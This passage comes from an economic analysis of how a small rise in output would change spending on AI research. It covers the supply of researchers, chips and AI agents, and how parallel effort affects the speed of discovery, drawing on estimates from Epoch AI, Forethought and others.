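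A second series uses the capital spending reported in the cloud companies' accounts. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, divides it by US GDP. The accounts are easy to check, but they include spending on warehouses and ordinary web hosting, and on data centres outside the US. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US central bank, add that the companies lease more and more of their data centres, so the accounts may increasingly leave out some AI infrastructure.

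Goldman Sachs uses a broader measure that includes intellectual property such as software. In November 2026, it forecast that yearly AI spending would pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027.

| Series | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in the United States (Juniewicz) | About 0.8% in early 2026 |
| All computing infrastructure in the United States (Juniewicz) | About 0.7% on average in 2015–2022, about 1.5% in early 2026 |
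| All capital spending by large cloud companies (Slok) | 0.3% in 2019, 0.6% in 2023, 1.4% in 2025, about 3% a year expected for 2027–2029 |
| AI hardware and intellectual property (Goldman Sachs) | Nearly 4% forecast for the end of 2027 |

Joining these series would make AI spending seem to have grown from 0.8% to 4% of the economy in under two years, but much of that increase comes from switching definitions. Each series still rises steeply on its own.

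None of these figures measures research spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and part of that served customers. A 1% rise in output could therefore change research spending by a different percentage than data-centre spending. A company short of cash might cut experiments first, because serving customers brings in money now, while experiments bring it in later, if at all. In that case, research spending would rise and fall more sharply than total AI spending.

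### A larger economy or a larger share?

Cloud companies' capital spending rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025. In the official accounts, GDP was about $21.5 trillion in 2019 and $30.8 trillion in 2025, so this spending grew from roughly $65 billion to $430 billion, a factor of 6.7. GDP itself grew by a factor of about 1.4, so economic growth could account for only a small part of the increase.

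That factor is the growth of the economy (1.43) times the growth of the share (4.67). Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that each part can be given as a fraction of the whole:

ln 1.43 + ln 4.67 = 0.36 + 1.54 = 1.90

The larger economy accounts for 0.36 of the 1.90, or 19%, and the larger share accounts for the other 81%. Because 0.3% is rounded, the economy's part could be between about 17% and 21%.

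These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for much of the growth in dollar output. Real output grew by only about 15% between 2019 and 2025. With both GDP and capital spending adjusted for general inflation, the larger economy accounts for about 8% of the increase in capital spending. If the companies' capital spending had stayed at 0.3% of GDP, they would have spent about $92 billion in 2025 instead of $430 billion.

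The part of the rise in AI spending that comes from economic growth continues to shrink. Slok's figures put the share of output spent on AI at 1.4% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2027. If output in dollars grows by 5% a year over those two years, economic growth will account for about 11% of the rise in spending.

This accounting doesn't establish what caused the share to rise. Some of the 81% might be due to prosperity, for instance if rich investors were more willing to gamble on a new technology. And some of the 19% might be due to AI.

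### AI spending also raises output

Building a data centre counts as investment, which is part of GDP. More AI spending therefore raises measured output directly, even before anyone uses the data centre, so causation between AI spending and output runs in both directions.

How much AI spending raises output depends on where the equipment comes from. GDP covers only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. If a US company spends $100 million on servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and US GDP doesn't change. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and companies in Mexico and other countries assemble many AI servers.

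Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that investment in technology added more than one percentage point to the annual rate of US growth in the first quarter of 2025, or about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, got three different answers for the same twelve months by changing the definition of technology and the treatment of imports.

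| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Part of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard economist | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to mid-2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrower definition | Year to mid-2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, narrower definition | Year to mid-2026 | Yes | 36% |

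The figures that subtract imports are the right ones for the effect on US output, but they are still uncertain. All of them include some technology unrelated to AI, which makes them too high. They may also leave out some income from AI. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics omit most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, because its products never pass through an American factory, and that US growth has therefore been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 points to growth in 2027 if semiconductors are fully counted, but only 0.2 points if they are left out.

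The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates how much the AI boom has added to the US economy by comparing actual spending on data centres and related equipment with its earlier trend. On the official data, the extra investment made US output 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025, or about 0.6% larger if the capital spending of the five biggest companies was fully included. By this measure, AI had already given the economy a good part of a 1% boost.

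AI also raises output through the stock market, because people whose shares have gone up tend to spend more. Knightley puts this effect at about 0.4% of US GDP, assuming households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. Knightley also attributes the entire rise in household financial assets since late 2022 to AI, which surely overstates the effect. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, puts it at roughly 0.5% for 2026.

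### Why the correlation is misleading

From 2019 to 2025, the cloud companies' spending grew about five times as much as output in dollars, using the logarithms above, and about twelve times as much after inflation. Neither ratio measures the pass-through from output to AI spending, because most of the rise in spending came from new expectations about AI, and output would have grown over those years anyway.

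Reverse causation can produce even stranger results. Imagine an economy with an output of 100 and AI spending of 1. A breakthrough excites investors, and AI spending doubles to 2. Imports make up 60% of the additional spending, so output rises by 0.4. AI spending has risen by 100% and output by 0.4%, so someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that 1% more output raises AI spending by 250%, even though the rise in output caused none of the extra spending.

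A third factor can also affect both output and AI spending. Lower interest rates, for example, encourage people to buy houses and companies to build data centres. The two then rise together even if neither affects the other.

The studies of ordinary research face a milder form of the same problem. Research counts as investment in the national accounts, and good news about technology can raise both research and output. But ordinary research budgets didn't grow sixfold in six years, so their correlation with output is less distorted. Measuring the pass-through for AI would require enough changes in output unrelated to AI, such as good harvests or unexpected tax cuts, to separate their effect from everything else that happened to AI in the same years. The AI boom has been too short to provide them.

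### A working estimate

For a lasting 1% boost, a pass-through of 1 fits both the constant share and the results from 22 countries. A value of about 0.5 is plausible if much of the extra output came from places and industries that buy little AI, and a value of about 2 is plausible if AI profits rose with the economy but research costs did not. Across this range, the extra worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would be between $5 billion and $20 billion a year, compared with the earlier figure of $10 billion.

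A boost could have a much larger effect if it convinced investors that the economy would keep growing faster, but they would then be responding to a change in the growth rate rather than to the 1%.

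## Can extra money quickly become researchers and computing power?

A 1% rise in AI spending usually buys less than 1% more people and machines, because part of it goes into higher prices. For small changes:

rise in spending (%) ≈ rise in prices (%) + rise in real inputs (%)

Suppose AI companies together rent 10 million chips at $10,000 each a year, or $100 billion in total. Their budgets rise by 1%, to $101 billion, and competition pushes the rent up by 0.6%, to $10,060. They can now afford about 10.04 million chips, or 0.4% more. The chips' owners receive $600 million of the extra $1 billion for the same 10 million chips as before.

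The split depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which suppliers offer more when the price rises by 1%. If that elasticity is *e*, the fraction of the extra spending that turns into real inputs is:

*e* / (1 + *e*)

If the elasticity of supply is 0, all the extra money goes into higher prices. If it is 1, half does, and if it is 4, a fifth does. The 0.4% in the example corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. Supply usually responds more over longer periods.

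A single company with 1% more money can get nearly 1% more researchers and chips by taking them from its rivals. A larger economy gives the rivals more money too, so the companies can't all do this at once.

### Researchers

The classic evidence on what research money buys concerns government funding. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Most research spending was salaries, and the number of scientists responded little to pay, so a significant part of any increase in federal funding went into higher wages. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence, gained most. Postrel, in *Rerouting the pork barrel*, points out that mining and civil engineers got no such rises. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the rises in the other fields.

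Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such funding produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If the estimate is 1% more research, the true increase would be 0.67% to 0.77%. He also found that companies without federal money were worse off because they too had to pay their engineers more. Extra money for AI could similarly make research more expensive for universities and for companies in other fields.

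A newer estimate is much less encouraging. Using US patents from 1970 to 2019, *Defensive Hiring* found that when the average stock-market value of patents in a field was 1% higher, the field had only 0.14% more inventors. The response was 0.17% before 1996 and 0.07% afterwards. If the elasticity of supply for AI researchers were 0.14, a 1% rise in spending on them would buy about 0.12% more researchers. This is probably too low, because a patent's value is only a rough guide to its inventor's pay. If inventors get only part of a rise in value, they respond more strongly to pay than these figures suggest.

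Pay for AI researchers has risen. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues tracked 42,000 of them over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts typical pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for most researchers at the leading labs and over $30 million for a few stars.

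Stars can earn this much without being thirty times as good as their colleagues. A small improvement to a model reaches close to a billion users at once, so a slight advantage can be worth a lot. Labs also can't easily replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because they have too few chips to test everyone's ideas. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all get their insights from the same two. When labs bid for stars, most of the money goes into pay, and the researchers mainly change employers.

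Public sources report total staff at the leading labs, but not how many are researchers. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023, according to The Information, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the number at about 5,300 for the end of September 2026. The growth rates and the 2025 figures below come from *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, which draws largely on market research firms.

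| Company | Staff in late 2023 | Staff in 2025 | Staff in September 2026 | Yearly growth, as estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 770 | 7,400 | – | 2.0 times |
| Google DeepMind | – | 6,700 | – | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic | 300 | 2,300 | 5,300 | 2.4 times |

Press reports tend to give lower numbers than the market research firms. Epoch AI's data, which rely on such reports, imply staff growth of 1.7 times a year at OpenAI and 3 times at Anthropic. Many of the new employees don't do research. Epoch AI examined the labs' job advertisements and found growth in technical roles that help clients use AI. If a third to a half of the 16,400 people in the 2025 column were researchers, which is only a guess, the three labs had about 5,500 to 8,200 researchers.

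This growth suggests that the labs can find more people when they want to. One per cent more staff would have been about 160 people in 2025, and the US technology industry employs 6.4 million. People with experience of training very large models are in short supply, because few can get that experience outside the labs. An extra 1% of money could therefore raise the number of researchers by almost 1% within a year or so, but it would raise the number with this experience by much less.

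### Chips, data centres and electricity

The labs spend more on computing than on salaries, so the supply of computing matters more. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait for more computing power. Labs that already use more wait longer, because larger amounts depend on slower parts of the supply chain. The amounts below are a lab's total investment in computing power, not the price of the building or factory.

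| Main constraint | Lab's investment in computing power | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

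Some data centres are exceptions. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, is scheduled to take four to five years.

A chip factory needs equipment that comes largely from one Dutch company, ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Installing the machines and reducing the number of faulty chips they produce takes longer still. Extra factory space for processors may not be enough. In 2025 the bottlenecks were in packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and in high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

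Adding electricity supply is also slow. Large American power plants, of 0.1 to 1 gigawatt, have historically taken two to six years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would need the output of about ten more 1-gigawatt plants within two years.

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the wait for more. Epoch applies this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it by 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay it to around 2035. The total delay is about five years, even though the growth amounts to fewer than two tenfold increases, because delays accumulate as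 the company grows.

The estimate also depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI assumes that they won't fund a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are too uncertain. They will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, then wait until the resulting models earn money before deciding on the next one. Investors wouldn't have to wait if better tests could predict how much a model would earn. Companies can also shorten the waits, for instance by applying for permits before they have the funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra wait might be only half as long as it assumed, although its article gives the assumed wait as eight months in one place and about a year in another.

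So far, spending has grown faster than the estimate assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that, as of November 2026, spending on computing was tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The most computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If OpenAI's spending of $15 billion tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2029. The predicted slowdown may still come, because the longest waits in the table apply to investments of about $300 billion.

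Prices already show some strain in the supply of computing power. AI chips have usually become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but their hourly rental price rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is growing demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Supply grew later in the year. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. Much of that increase was probably in preparation before the price rise, because chip production takes a long time to plan.

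Anthropic, for example, has money and still has to wait. By mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion and had about $131 billion left. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A 1% change in the economy next year would hardly alter what it receives under those contracts.

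### Could the labs use more of the chips that already exist?

The world had about 16 million AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, counted as Nvidia H100s of the same total computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38%:

| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (millions of H100s) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
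| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 |

The other 62% is used for things like choosing advertisements, running smaller companies' models and generating images. Frontier labs can rent some of it without waiting for a new factory. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, by then equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

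OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing power for long at the present pace. If they have 20% now, and their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total.

A 1% boost in output wouldn't necessarily help AI labs take a larger share of chips, because advertisers and cloud customers would also have more to spend. The labs would gain chips from other users only if their budgets rose by more than everyone else's.

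Labs can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could use 1% more for research by using 1% less for customers, and it could start almost immediately. If it stopped serving customers, it could roughly double its research computing, but it would lose the income that pays for the chips. More money from investors makes moving chips to research easier, because a lab can do without some of its sales for a while.

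Chips are easy to move between research projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after finding early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59%, but increased use for other models made up for about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

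### Research labour by the hour

Until recently, a lab that wanted more research labour had to hire people, and if the field had too few, training more took years. Now a lab with enough chips can start another hundred AI agents in minutes. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the mistakes.

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the humans. The median researcher used over $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. The heaviest users may therefore cost their employer more in computing than in salary.

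However, an agent's hour isn't equal to a researcher's hour. OpenAI thinks its agents can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. Over the previous six months, humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR has proposed a way to compare what agents and people cost for the same research progress. Agents' early results, from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, were underwhelming, although The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change this.

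AI agents run on the same chips that labs use for experiments and for serving customers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research and uses 80,000 for experiments and 20,000 for agents. If it doubles the number of agents without getting more chips, it has to cut experiments by a quarter, even though the agents will produce more ideas to test.

The value of that exchange depends on how well thinking can replace testing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates from data on four companies that labour replaces computing power easily if experiments of any size count, but hardly at all if only experiments near the size of the largest models do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the chips for agents and the chips for experiments as separate inputs, because a shortage of either could hold research back. Human researchers could also remain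 a bottleneck if agents lack the judgement to pick good problems. The number of agents that can usefully work together may also be limited.

OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their spending on agents about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, their spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The supply of chips can't grow nearly as fast, so either the growth in spending will slow or chips will have to be moved to agents from other uses.

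Better models and software get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew 2.6 times, so the same computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes how technology can help even when the numbers of researchers and chips are fixed, both by raising the amount of research that AI can do per chip and by reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. Neither requires a larger budget for chips, though both usually depend on earlier research spending.

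Agents therefore make it easier to spend extra money when researchers are scarce, but harder when chips are scarce. A lab that can't hire enough engineers can now spend the money on agents, but if all labs do this, they push up the price of computing.

### How much of the 1% gets through?

The evidence covers waiting times and prices but not the elasticity of supply for AI chips, so the elasticities below are guesses that fit the waiting times.

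| Time after spending rises by 1% | What can expand | Assumed elasticity | Extra real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Hiring, and use of existing chips | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–0.4% |
| Two to three years | Data centres, power plants and existing chip factories | 1–4 | 0.5–0.8% |
| Five years or more | New chip factories, and the number of trained specialists | 9 or more | 0.9% or more |

The figures for the first year could be too low for some kinds of boost. If output rose because factories everywhere became 1% more productive, chipmakers would produce about 1% more with their existing equipment, and the labs could buy more chips without driving up the price. If output rose because consumers spent more, chipmakers would have no more to sell at first, and the labs would have to wait for new capacity.

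## How much faster does research go when more people and machines work at once?

If AI labs end up with 1% more researchers and 1% more computing power, discoveries should come faster, but probably by less than 1%. Economic models of research commonly assume a gain of 0.5% or 0.6%, but nobody has measured it well.

### A model of discovery

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a version of the standard model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones. (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI.) The model has two inputs. Research labour, *L*, is the thinking that people or AI systems do, and *E* is experimental compute. Together they make up research effort:

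research effort = *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α

The weight α, between 0 and 1, determines how much labour matters compared with computing power. If α is 0.5, 1% more of either raises research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more of both raises it by 1%.

Algorithm quality, *A*, doubles when researchers find a way to get the same ability from half the computing power. It improves at this rate:

d*A*/d*t* = *a* × *A*^(1−β) × (*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α)^λ

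Here d*A*/d*t* is the improvement per unit of time, *a* is a constant that sets the scale, λ is the parallelisation exponent, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, the same effort would improve algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.25, the yearly percentage improvement falls by about 16% each time algorithm quality doubles.

The table gives the increase in the rate of discovery for several values of λ, with α at 0.5:

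| λ | 1% more of both inputs | Twice as much of both | 1% more labour only | Twice as much labour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 23% | 0.15% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 41% | 0.25% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 52% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 0.5% | 41% |

A permanent increase in research inputs speeds up progress only temporarily. Labs find the easier ideas sooner and then face harder ones, so their lead over the original path stops growing. Each 1% of additional effort eventually makes algorithms λ/β per cent better than they would have been, or 2.4% with Forethought's central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β.

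### Why twice the effort brings less than twice the progress

A bakery with twice the staff and ovens can make twice as much of the same bread, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Suppose a field has ten promising ideas and each team independently picks one at random. Ten teams will test 6.5 different ideas on average and twenty will test 8.8, so doubling the number of teams increases the number of different ideas tested by only 35%.

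New recruits may also be less productive than existing staff. If a lab has hired the best applicants first and its newest recruits contribute half as much as the average researcher, 1% more staff adds only 0.5% more useful work.

Larger groups also spend more time on coordination, although AI agents may lose less time to it than people do. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, notes that new agents can start with all the knowledge of existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also tend to approach problems in similar ways, so they duplicate more work. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

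Finally, some steps have to wait for others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to people working with AI agents. If *p* is the fraction of a job that workers can divide among themselves and *N* is the number of workers, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

When workers can divide 90% of the job, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. Adding 1% more workers speeds up the group of ten by 0.47%, but the group of a hundred by only 0.08%. On a single project, λ therefore falls as the group grows, so a fixed value can be accurate only over a limited range of group sizes.

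A bigger group can also take on more problems instead of finishing one sooner. AI has plenty of open problems, so λ is probably higher for the whole field than for one project. Cities even seem to have increasing returns. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites research in which patents grow with city population to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large has about 2.2 times as many. This may be partly because inventive people move to large cities, which wouldn't help the world as a whole.

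### How large is λ?

Forethought uses 0.6 for λ and acknowledges in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about the value. It therefore lets the exponent on labour, α times λ, range from 0.15 to 0.6, which puts λ between 0.3 and 1.2 if α is 0.5. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* saw no justification for the estimate and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also assumes its relationship, in which research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

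Historical data can't easily pin down λ, because research effort and algorithm quality have both grown fairly steadily, which mostly reveals the ratio λ/β. If quality has doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of effort, λ could be 1 and β 0.71, or λ could be 0.5 and β 0.36. Both pairs fit the past equally well, but 1% more effort would at first speed up discovery by 1% with the first pair and by 0.5% with the second. Telling them apart requires a sudden change in effort that is unrelated to everything else going on, and AI research has had few of those.

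Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of the ratio, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
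| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Epoch AI measured research effort in image recognition by the number of researchers in the field. The estimate would be wrong if the average researcher got better or worse over time. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so it may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, and Forethought divided one rate by the other.

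Whitfill and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If that is right, 1% more research effort eventually makes OpenAI's algorithms about 0.95% better than they would have been, less than half the 2.4% that Forethought's values imply.

Forethought's own best guess for the returns to labour alone is 1.2. It started with the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments. It doubled the figure to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then lowered it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing in its scenario, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen by 2030. The adjustments are larger than the difference between most of the fields in the table. Two of the adjustments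 assume a fixed stock of chips, so they don't apply to a slightly larger economy in which labs keep buying more.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them. An experimenter could, for example, give some research teams twice the usual computing power and compare how fast they and other teams progress. Since the experimenter chooses when and by how much the inputs change, the effect of λ would show up before ideas became much harder to find.

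Until someone does this, λ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and 0.6 is a reasonable middle value. If 1% more spending eventually buys 0.9% more people and machines, discovery would speed up by 0.3% to 0.9%, with a central guess of about 0.5%. In the first year, the same money buys only 0.1% to 0.4% more people and machines, so the central guess is a speedup of 0.06% to 0.24%.

### Can more thinking make up for too few chips?

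Labs can usually hire people faster than they can get new data centres, so a boost in output might at first bring more labour than computing power. How much the extra labour helps depends on whether researchers can make do with less computing power each, for example by running fewer, better-designed experiments or using smaller models.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, companies use σ per cent more computing power per employee. If σ is above 1, companies can fairly easily replace one with the other. If it is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

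Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main estimate is 2.58. When they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 0.

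The two estimates come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and labs used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily substitute computing power for labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Labs still bought these experiments, which suggests that they had no alternative.

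The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest nearly the opposite, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing that year. The employee counts include sales and office staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

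The main estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, which would make labour and compute complements. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a drop below 1 seems substantial when the question is whether σ is above or below 1.

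This dispute is important for forecasts in which AI systems supply thousands of times more research labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. For a 1% change, σ hardly matters unless it is close to 0. The table assumes that labour and compute start with equal weights and leaves out λ:

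| Extra labour, with the same compute | Research effort if σ = 1 | If σ = 0.83 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.5% more | 0.5% more | No change |
| Twice as much | 1.41 times | 1.40 times | No change |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 6 times | No change |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | No change |

The weight α matters more for small changes. If a lab divides its money sensibly, the last dollar spent on staff should be as useful as the last dollar spent on chips, and α then equals labour's share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to the chips that run AI researchers. At Z.ai, labour's share was 28% in the first half of 2025. If α is 0.28 and λ is 0.6, then 1% more compute speeds up discovery by 0.43%, and 1% more labour speeds it up by 0.17%.

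Researchers seem to think compute matters less than this. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, asked some of them how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to progress 40% more slowly. If the same exponent held for small changes, 1% more compute would speed them up by about 0.22%. It may not hold, because researchers who lose most of their chips drop their least promising experiments first.

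Whitfill and colleagues also attribute more progress to compute than to staff in their forecasts of METR's measure of AI ability. In a rough calculation, halving the growth of compute while staff growth stays the same slows progress by about 45%, compared with 50% if staff growth halves too. Staff growth would then account for only about a tenth of progress. The calculation counts the compute used to train models as well as the compute used for experiments, so it doesn't isolate the value of experiments.

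*TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems, provides some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. The model Claude Opus 5.0 chose which AI experiments to run at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, it had to keep writing between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. The more it wrote, the more efficiently it used its experimental compute. But the extra thinking also uses chips, so a lab that is short of them has to decide whether thinking or running experiments is the better use.

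### Is there a ceiling on useful parallel work?

In the standard model, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Even with λ at 0.5, a million times the effort means a thousand times the speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat.

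He proposes that the useful amount of research effort at any time is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(research inputs, parallelisation limit)

The limit depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for managing teams of AI agents would also raise it.

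Labs cannot get around the limit by trying everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test. A training run also takes time however many chips a lab has, because some of its calculations need the results of earlier ones.

Trammell is mainly interested in what happens after AI systems can do all AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In the usual models this loop can produce an explosion of ever faster progress. He distinguishes three cases:

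- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit never gets in the way and the usual result stands.
- If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

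A 1% boost is so small that the ceiling on useful research effort matters only if research has already reached it or is very close. Suppose today's methods can use 100 units of research effort and the labs have 80. A 1% boost gives them 80.8, and all of the addition is useful. If they already had 120, the addition would be useless until the ceiling rose.

Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter constraint in the past. That still seems true of AI research as a whole, given how much the labs pay for additional researchers and chips. But spending on AI agents has recently been growing much faster than spending on anything else, and if agents reach their own ceiling first, 1% more of them would achieve very little. Returns probably shrink gradually as a field approaches its limit, as in Amdahl's law, rather than abruptly, as in his formula.

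### What happens when labs add agents?

Trammell suggests looking for the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. In the paper behind his article, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he also suggests looking at past improvements to such a model. Different teams could have found these improvements at the same time if each one works without the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

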